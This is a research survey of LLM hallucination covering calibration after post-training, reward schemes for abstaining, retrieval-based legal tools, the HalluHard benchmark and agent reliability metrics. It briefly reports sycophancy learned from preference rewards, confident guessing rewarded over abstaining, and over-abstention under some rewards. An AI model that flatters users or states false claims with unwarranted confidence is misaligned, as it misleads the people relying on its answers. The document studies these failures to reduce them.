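Leaderboards influence a model through its developers' choices, whereas the rewards used in post-training change its parameters directly. In preference alignment, the rewards often come from a second network called a reward model. It learns to predict which responses human judges would prefer, then scores the assistant's responses during training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often give confident responses higher scores whether or not they are correct.

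Judges also like answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes. Training on their choices can produce sycophancy, in which a model goes along with the user's beliefs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts this as a calibration problem, because the model's confidence then follows the user's opinion instead of the model's chance of being right.

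OpenAI's charts showed GPT-4's calibration getting worse after reinforcement learning, but they covered only that model and multiple-choice questions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on four families of models, using open-ended questions about trivia and mathematics. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the pretrained models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

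They attribute the difference to what each kind of training penalises. Pretraining tends to correct miscalibration because better calibration lowers the average penalty for predicting text, but training that rewards only preferred or correct answers doesn't encourage this correction. Consistent with this explanation, the pretrained version of Mistral 7B and the instruction-tuned version, which also learned by predicting text, were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences.

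Writing out reasoning before an answer also worsened calibration in mathematics, even in pretrained models. These models were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but was often only slightly more common than the next.

Other measurements mostly agree. *DiCal* (2026) found Llama 3.1 8B well calibrated before post-training and significantly overconfident after it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on answers a program can check made already overconfident models even more overconfident. The loss of calibration seems reversible, since *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored good calibration in a small Qwen model with another round of training on example answers.

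The effect varies. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after reinforcement learning, confidence became informative only once the model had committed to a line of reasoning, so the result depends partly on when researchers measure confidence. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning image-reading models improved their calibration more often than it harmed it.

### Reasoning models that hallucinated more

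In April 2025, OpenAI reported that two new reasoning models hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models store less information. It observed that o3 produced more claims overall, and so more correct and more false ones, but said the cause needed more research.

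If both columns are shares of all questions, as the company's SimpleQA figures suggest, o1 gave neither a right nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of the questions, and o3 to only 8%. o3's accuracy is 12 points higher, but subtracting hallucinated answers from right ones puts o1 ahead, 31 to 26. This is the pattern to expect if training rewarded attempts, though OpenAI's figures can't show that it did.

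### Rewards for holding back

If rewards cause part of the problem, changing them should help. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It used a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If "I don't know" and a false answer both earn −1, the model doesn't learn to prefer one over the other. With the three-level reward, abstaining earns more than the false answer, so the model learns to prefer it.

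They compared this with other kinds of training on Llama 3.1 8B. These are averages over four sets of questions, which the model answered without documents to consult:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Examples with true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Examples, with "I don't know" on questions it always failed | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
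| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the highest accuracy and eliminated abstention, as expected from the incentive argument. The three-level reward cut errors by more than half, with about one fewer right answer per 100 questions. It also did much better than the "I don't know" labels at nearly the same rate of abstention, so it must have taught the model to abstain on more suitable questions. On one of the four sets, when the model had documents to consult, errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

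Another approach keeps the answer but makes the model attach an honest confidence to it. For Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and receives

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, and it then equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving its most promising answer and stating its real chance of being right.

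A logarithmic penalty for poor confidence lacks this property. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The model could score zero instead by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several facts, some of them missing from the documents supplied. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model had 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, compared with 62.1% and 0.03 with their own reward. On six other sets of questions, average calibration error was 0.40 for the pretrained model, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new reward. The improvement only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also reports that such methods leave models overconfident on unfamiliar data and can make their reasoning worse.

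### Obeying a stated threshold

Even when a model states its confidence, someone must still decide how much is enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. When other researchers tried this earlier, the threshold made almost no difference to the hallucination rate.

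He and colleagues traced that failure to a routine step in the training algorithm, which divides rewards by how widely they vary within a group of responses to the same question. Suppose a group has two wrong answers and two abstentions. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. At 90%, it loses 9 points, so they are −9, −9, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets of rewards into −1, −1, 1 and 1, which erases the difference between the thresholds. The difference survives only in groups that also contain a right answer, and those were rare.

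Leaving out the division restored the signal. But the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a few huge penalties can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds during training. This doesn't change how confident the model must be for answering to be worthwhile, because every reward at a given threshold is multiplied by the same amount.

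As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, their 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining about 19% of the time to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, so it responded clearly to the instruction but still fell short of the 90% requested.

The method worked worst on obscure facts. On a revised version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model got only 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. Across all the thresholds, the accuracy of its answers fell short of the target by an average of 37 points, about the same as for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, even though it abstained more often. The training questions had covered mathematics and multi-step reasoning, so the model may have had little chance to learn which obscure facts it lacked.

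### Setting the threshold

Even if a model obeyed a confidence threshold perfectly, someone would have to choose the threshold. Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They also accept that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They argue that a test is fair even with an arbitrary threshold, as long as it states the threshold, and that testing at several thresholds shows whether a model adjusts. That works for benchmarks, but an assistant's developer still has to choose a default, and the assistant will then guess too often for some users and decline to answer too often for others.

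A badly chosen reward can also make a model abstain far too often. When Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on "I don't know" labels, it abstained on 79% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. With the three-level reward, the model still abstained on 68.5% of questions, but it answered 18.6% correctly and made about as few errors as the model trained on labels. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severe losses, particularly in larger models. Over-abstention therefore seems to depend on how the reward is tuned, although small models seem to leave less room for tuning.

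### Would people use a cautious assistant?

The commercial objection to abstaining is that customers may leave an assistant that keeps saying "I don't know" for one that always replies. The preference for confident responses in training data supports this. SimpleQA exaggerates the problem because its questions are deliberately hard, and an assistant that abstains on half of them would abstain much less often in everyday use.

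The repeated comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini gives a rough idea of how much users would have to dislike abstention to prefer o4-mini. This estimate counts each right answer as worth 1 point to the user. If abstaining does no harm, GPT-5-mini is the better choice when a wrong answer does more than 0.08 points of harm. If a wrong answer does 1 point of harm, each "I don't know" would have to do about 0.85 points of harm before o4-mini became preferable. Few people would consider an admission of ignorance almost as harmful as a false answer they believed.

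That calculation assumes that users eventually find out which answers were false. A user who never checks will see that one assistant nearly always has an answer and another often doesn't, and may well rate the first higher. A company that trains on those ratings would then reward guessing again.

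## Why have retrieval and checking reduced the problem without ending it?

Retrieval fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question, so a model that lacks a fact can look it up instead of guessing or abstaining. This works very well on short factual questions. GPT-5 got about half of the SimpleQA questions right without search. With search, its reasoning version got 95.1% right, according to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026). There is little room for improvement on this test, because an estimated 3% of its own answers are wrong. Even with retrieval, error rates are far higher on harder questions, and many of the errors come with a link to a real source.

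### From a question to a citation

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers, went wrong at almost every step of answering a question. The researchers had asked it about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional.

The system first has to turn the question into a search. Many systems convert it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They often compare the question's list $q$ with each document's list $d$ by the formula

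$$\text{similarity}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

which gives 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Nothing in this arithmetic tests whether Judge Wilgarten existed. A search can also miss the point of a perfectly good question. One bar exam question asks whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, and the answer depends on the law of negligence. Ask Practical Law AI, a tool from Thomson Reuters, instead fetched documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

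The search then returns the closest documents it can find, even if none is relevant, just as the three-class classifier had to assign the teapot to one of its classes. For Judge Wilgarten it returned *Luther v. Locke*, an order from 2010, probably because the plaintiff was named William Luther and the roughly 900-word order contains the word "judge" nine times. In law, a document can also match the question closely and still be the wrong one, because it comes from another jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it.

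Next, the model has to read the search results, and it can misread them. Lexis+ AI attributed the order to Wilgarten and, one sentence later, mentioned "Judge Ellis's decision". Judge Brinkema had written the order, which involved an earlier decision by Judge Ellis. Models also misread relevant documents. An answer from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research included the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, but the passage it cited only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game.

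Lexis+ AI's answer followed the question's premise and called the order notable, although the order was unpublished and had been cited only once outside its own case.

The citation linked to a real case, so in the narrowest sense it met LexisNexis's advertised promise of "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A user who clicked the link and saw a real court order might well have stopped checking there. Some of the answers from Westlaw's tool repeated rules from overruled cases with no citation, which made the claims most likely to be false the hardest to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added its citations after writing the text and left out any case marked as overruled.

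### The legal research tools of 2024

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested three such tools in the spring of 2024. They publicly registered 202 questions before the test, so they could not pick out the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers scored every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a statement, even if the statement was true. An additional scorer, working only from the written instructions, agreed with the original scores on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

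Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it refused to answer or answered without sources 62% of the time. It hallucinated in nearly half of its remaining answers. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, but the companies had claimed much more, with a Thomson Reuters executive saying hallucinations were reduced "to nearly zero".

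Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A longer answer has more chances to contain a false statement, so length probably explains part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate.

The researchers worked out likely causes by comparing each answer with the list of documents the tool had fetched. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. Some answers had several causes.

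| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread a source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI most and Westlaw's tool much less, because Westlaw's tool often had suitable documents but reported the opposite of what the court decided. The figures in the last row are low because the tools usually handled false premises well, despite the Wilgarten example.

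The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not reflect a lawyer's everyday use of the tools. The results are also now outdated, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, but Fan and colleagues reused many of the questions to test newer models.

### HalluHard

HalluHard contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers had 5 to 30 citations, and half had more than 1,000. After each answer, another model wrote a follow-up question as the user, until the conversation had three turns. Every question came with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

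To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 of the 250 conversations in each of the three non-programming subjects and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 per subject. An automated checker searched for each cited source, downloaded the full text where it could, including PDFs, and selected the passages most relevant to the claim. GPT-5-mini then judged whether the source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination.

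Under this strict standard, a claim fails if its citation has the wrong year or its source supports only part of it. In one example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but the benchmark requires answers that do not change over time.

Two models were tested both with and without web search. The figures for the first three subjects are percentages of checked claims. The programming figures are percentages of answers that contain at least one invented package, import or function, so the average mixes two kinds of rate.

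| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | No | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons, often by a lot. The rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 on law and by 3.3 points for Claude on programming, but chance alone could produce differences of that size, since each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 answers.

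The remaining errors were mostly of the kind that a link conceals. On the research questions, these are the shares of claims that failed each check:

| Model | Web search | Source wrong or missing | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

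With search, both models nearly always cited real sources, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims and almost a third of Claude's still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not directly open PDFs from the links they found, so a model could find a paper without reading it in full. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. That probably explains some of Claude's advantage, because an encyclopedia page is easier to read in full than a PDF.

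The legal figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024. Claude's 33.0% is a share of claims, while Westlaw's 33% was a share of whole answers, and an answer with several claims is more likely to contain an error than any single claim in it. The later test also covered general-purpose models searching the web, not products built on a legal database. Still, nothing in its results suggests that web search had made legal answers safe to use unchecked by the end of 2025.

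Reasoning before answering helped some models. GPT-5.2's error rate on the legal questions was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude's rate stayed at about 45% at every setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. More reasoning also tended to produce longer answers, with more claims and sources that could be wrong.

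In a separate test of 350 short questions, the models tended to abstain when asked about paintings and papers that did not exist, but often invented details about real, obscure ones. This fits the mechanism that Anthropic found in Claude, where a vaguely familiar name was enough to switch off the default refusal. It is also a problem for retrieval when the model decides whether to search. If the model searches only when it detects that it lacks the answer, it may skip the search for the very half-familiar names that need it.

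### Errors that carry over

A chatbot normally receives the whole conversation at each turn, including its own earlier answers. If its first answer cites a court case that does not exist and the user asks how later courts applied it, the input now contains both the invented case and a question that assumes it is real. Further discussion of the case becomes a likely continuation because it is consistent with the conversation, even though it is false.

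Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Some incorrect references from the first answer to a research question also reappeared in later answers. The share that reappeared ranged from 3.7% (16 of 433) for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% (34 of 166) for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.

They attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes. The repeated references are direct evidence that this happens, but most of the incorrect references did not recur, so repetition can explain only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may account for some of the rest. In the legal conversations, the simulated user had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles, and narrower questions tend to require rarer facts. Replacing the first answer with a corrected one and then asking the same follow-ups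 would show how much of the rise comes from carried-over errors.

In programming, the rate fell over the three turns. Those conversations started with broad requests and narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which gave the model fewer chances to make things up. So a long conversation does not by itself make a model less accurate.

Searching again at each turn could stop one error from leading to others, provided that the system looks up the case again instead of relying on its earlier answer. Starting a new conversation also removes the error from the input, but it removes all the useful information there too.

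### A second look

The check that requires the fewest resources is to run the same model again, either to check its first answer or to generate a second one for comparison. Abstaining when two answers disagree, which removed at least a third of the errors on SimpleQA, takes roughly three times the computation of a single answer. Semantic entropy uses about ten answers and needs correspondingly more computation. These methods catch slips and guesses but miss anything the model gets wrong every time. A second pass adds no new information because the same parameters produce and check the answer.

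A second model has different parameters and somewhat different training, so it can catch errors specific to the first. It may also be smaller and cheaper to run, since comparing a sentence with a document is usually easier than writing the sentence. The company Vectara has used a detection model since 2023 to rank language models by how faithfully they handle the documents they are given. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* acknowledges the limits of such detectors and reports substantially better results from a language model that judges answers using examples of hallucinations that people have marked.

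In a debate, several models answer separately, receive one another's answers, and then revise their own or argue before a judge. This suits mistakes that are obvious once pointed out, such as a faulty step in a calculation. It also takes a lot of computation. Three models that each answer once and revise twice produce nine answers, and the prompts get longer each round because they include the other models' answers. If all three start with the same error, there is no disagreement to expose it, and their agreement may make a judge more confident in it.

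Extra checkers help less when they miss the same errors. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80 of the false ones but also rejects 5% of the true ones. In the third column, each new checker misses false claims independently of the others. In the fourth, 15 of the false claims come from a misconception that every checker shares.

| Checkers | True claims rejected | False claims left, independent checkers | False claims left, shared misconception |
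|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 88 | 4 | 15 |
| 3 | 128 | 1 | 15 |

With one checker, the two cases give the same result. With three, independent checkers remove almost every error, while checkers that share a misconception still leave 15 errors and reject more true claims with each checker added. Real models are probably somewhere in between, because companies train them on much of the same public text and sometimes on one another's output.

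Correcting a misconception that models share takes evidence from outside the models, such as the profiles that let a checker reliably spot errors about pairs of similar scientists. Fan and colleagues compared their checker, which uses full texts, with an older one that uses only the short extracts a search engine displays. Their checker matched human judgments of whether a source supported a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the older one. The comparison used only about 120 claims from ten answers, so the gap amounts to roughly seven claims.

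A checker can have the right document and still misread it, as the legal tools did. In HalluHard, GPT-5-mini judged several models from its own family, and it might overlook misreadings that it shares with them. Magesh and colleagues ruled out letting the legal tools check themselves, because the tools were already failing at the task of deciding whether a case supports a statement. The researchers did this by hand instead, which was slow and expensive.

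### When a computer can check the answer

Some answers, such as code, can be checked without relying on a language model's judgement. One invented function in Fan and colleagues' examples is `pandas.read_jsonl`, which sounds like part of pandas, a popular data library for Python. Python stops with an error message when it reaches that line. Installing the packages and running the program would expose most of the inventions that HalluHard counts in programming, often within seconds. HalluHard's rates therefore describe code that nobody has yet run. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 28.7% of its answers about Python and in 62.0% of those about Elixir, a much less common language. A model that can run its own code may find and fix such errors before the user sees them.

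A program that runs without errors can still be wrong, though. An invented function causes no error if the test never calls it, and an invented package will install normally if somebody has published one under that name. A program can also run perfectly and compute the wrong thing. Tests catch some of these faults, but only in the cases someone thought to test.

Mathematical proofs allow a stronger check. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so it rejects invented steps, however plausible they look. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

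No comparable program can check a sentence about what a court decided. Someone has to find the decision, read it and judge whether the sentence is a fair account. Two postgraduate students who did this kind of work on ten research answers for Fan and colleagues needed around ten hours, and they disagreed with each other on 7.5% of the judgements about whether a source supported a claim. If careful readers disagree that often, an automatic checker has no perfect standard to match.

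Mechanical checks also make training easier, because a program can reward correct answers millions of times, regardless of how confident they sound. This probably helps explain why models have improved so quickly in mathematics and programming. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model released in September 2026 solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check.

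### OpenAI's own figures

The same announcement reports that Astra scored 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to be the test that the announcement describes elsewhere as measuring misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, such as saying that it can open a file when it can't. That test does not measure how often Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

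For ordinary factual errors, OpenAI published a better measure in 2025, based on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The lowest of these rates is far below the 38.2% that the newer GPT-5.2 scored on HalluHard with search. The two results are compatible because people ask ChatGPT many easy questions, whereas HalluHard concentrates on specialised ones. A true claim can also fail in HalluHard if its citation is faulty.

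In October 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* advertised a "significant step up on factuality" for a cheaper model. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that factual error rates fell from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's own tests at low reasoning effort. Blake interprets the second figure as one faulty response in six and calls it the minimum error rate businesses should expect in use.

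The drop from 53.6% to 16.7% doesn't show that Terra makes two thirds fewer errors on the questions people ordinarily ask. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers Terra, is about "cases flagged by users". If the numbers come from that test, they describe questions that had already caused trouble, and the error rate in everyday use should be a good deal lower. The selection could also explain part of the improvement. Some errors are random, so even the model that made them would get some of the flagged questions right on a second attempt. The drop is probably too large to come from that alone.

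## What does it mean to treat hallucination as a reliability problem, and how reliable are models now?

An average error rate leaves out much of what users need to know. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 5% of its answers, its users would also want to know whether it gets the same questions wrong every time, whether slightly rewording a question can cause a mistake, whether anything in the answer warns them, and how much damage a mistake can do. Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear reactors measure these things separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied that practice to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks, such as updating a database, by using other software.

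### What accuracy leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. If $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the agent's score for that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

and its overall consistency is the average of these scores. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. One always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other succeeds half the time at every task, so it scores 0. People can give the consistent agent the tasks it is able to do, but they have to check everything the other one produces. The formula also gives full marks for failing the same task every time, so high consistency doesn't mean that an agent is right.

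An agent is robust if it still succeeds after a harmless change, such as a reworded instruction, a new date format or a tool that briefly stops responding. If such changes lower its accuracy from 80% to 72%, its robustness is 0.9. An agent is predictable if its stated confidence shows when it will fail. The researchers measure this with the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues also built into their reward.

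Safety, in this scheme, depends on how often an agent breaks a rule and how serious the result is. The worst violation in a task gets a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of the violations}$$

An agent that deletes a customer database in 1% of its tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that makes a minor slip in 4% of them. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement because averages can hide rare disasters. American aviation regulators set a far stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

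Hallucination is mainly a failure of predictability. If an answer is wrong but clearly expresses doubt, the user knows to check it, and it isn't strictly a hallucination. A developer who takes this view can accept some errors, as long as they are rare, limited to kinds of question that people can foresee, and accompanied by a warning.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had improved much more. Their consistency measure depends partly on accuracy, although they describe their measures as independent of it. An agent with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96 on consistency, so some of the gap should close as models approach perfect accuracy. The study appeared in February 2026, before the current leading models were released. It covers ordinary variation and accidental faults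 but not deliberate attacks, so good scores would not satisfy the researchers who called for security-style testing in 2018.

### Why one error in a hundred is too many

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and one invented file name or misread figure can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $p^n$:

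| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. Cutting its error rate from 1% to 0.1% improves single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point, but raises its chance of finishing the task to 90%.

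Real errors are not independent, which can raise or lower the share of tasks an agent completes. Suppose the average error rate is still 1% per step, but all the errors occur in one tenth of the tasks, where the rate is 10%. The agent then completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. If people can tell in advance which tasks belong to the difficult tenth, they can do those themselves. An agent that detects and corrects nine out of ten of its own errors also completes about 90%. But an early mistake can cause later ones, as when the models in HalluHard repeated their own incorrect references.

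### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, wrote the test in families of four prompts, each with an original and three variations that need the same skill. A variation might rename the people in a puzzle or rearrange the objects in a picture, and its answer may differ from the original's. The test has 136 families, or 544 prompts.

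They ran each of 18 models six times on every prompt, without web search or other tools. If $c$ of the $n = 6$ answers are right, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers drawn from the six is right, called pass@k, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the chance that all $k$ are right, written pass^k, is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

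Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ answers out of $n$. With $k = 4$, the two measures quickly separate:

| Right answers out of 6 | One attempt (pass@1) | At least one of four right (pass@4) | All four right (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

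For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the pass^4 scores of its four prompts, which gives the chance that 16 answers, four to each prompt, are all right. This is a severe standard, since a model that gets 23 of 24 answers right in a family has 96% accuracy but a family score of 33%.

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. Their family scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% on single attempts and 18.6% on families.

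Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one of a panel of older models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the prompts were finished, which makes the test fairer to them, but the panel ended up with three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If newer models share the weaknesses of older ones from the same company, this selection would favour OpenAI, whose models took three of the top four places.

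People also do less well on the test than its name implies. Four people tried each original prompt once, without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers kept only the prompts that at least three of them solved. People answered those prompts correctly 90.8% of the time, slightly below the single-attempt score of each of the top 12 models. Most people would make slips answering 16 such questions in a row, but nobody measured how many would get all 16 right, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' family scores.

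### Errors that stick to one question

The family scores also show how errors cluster. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a model with 97.8% accuracy would get all 16 answers right about 70% of the time, because $0.978^{16} \approx 0.70$. Kelly and colleagues instead raise the average pass^4 to the fourth power, which assumes only that the four prompts in a family are independent. The table gives both baselines, calculated from their published scores.

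| Model | One attempt right | All 16 right, if every attempt were independent | All 16 right, if only the prompts were independent | All 16 right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
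| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |

All six models did much better than they would have if every attempt were independent, because their errors tend to recur on the same prompts. But they did only slightly better than the other baseline, so a model's failure on one prompt is only weak evidence that it will fail closely related ones. Among the top 12 models, most families with any errors had them on just one of the four prompts. The models evidently have the skill that a family tests but sometimes fail to apply it, and a user who has seen a model answer three similar questions correctly can't safely assume it will get the fourth right.

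GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. It was right at least once in four attempts on 97.9% of the prompts, and right all four times on 97.5%. Almost all of its errors therefore come from about 11 prompts that it gets wrong nearly every time. Because it is so consistent, asking it again or measuring semantic entropy would expose hardly any of these errors. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from prompts that a model always got wrong, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

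Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models got the same variation wrong, and that variation accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed attempts. A second model is therefore a weaker check than its own accuracy would suggest. Some of these shared errors might be faults in the test. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the failures and judged only 3% of the wrong answers to be possibly correct, but each remaining bad prompt could lower a top model's family score by up to 0.7 points.

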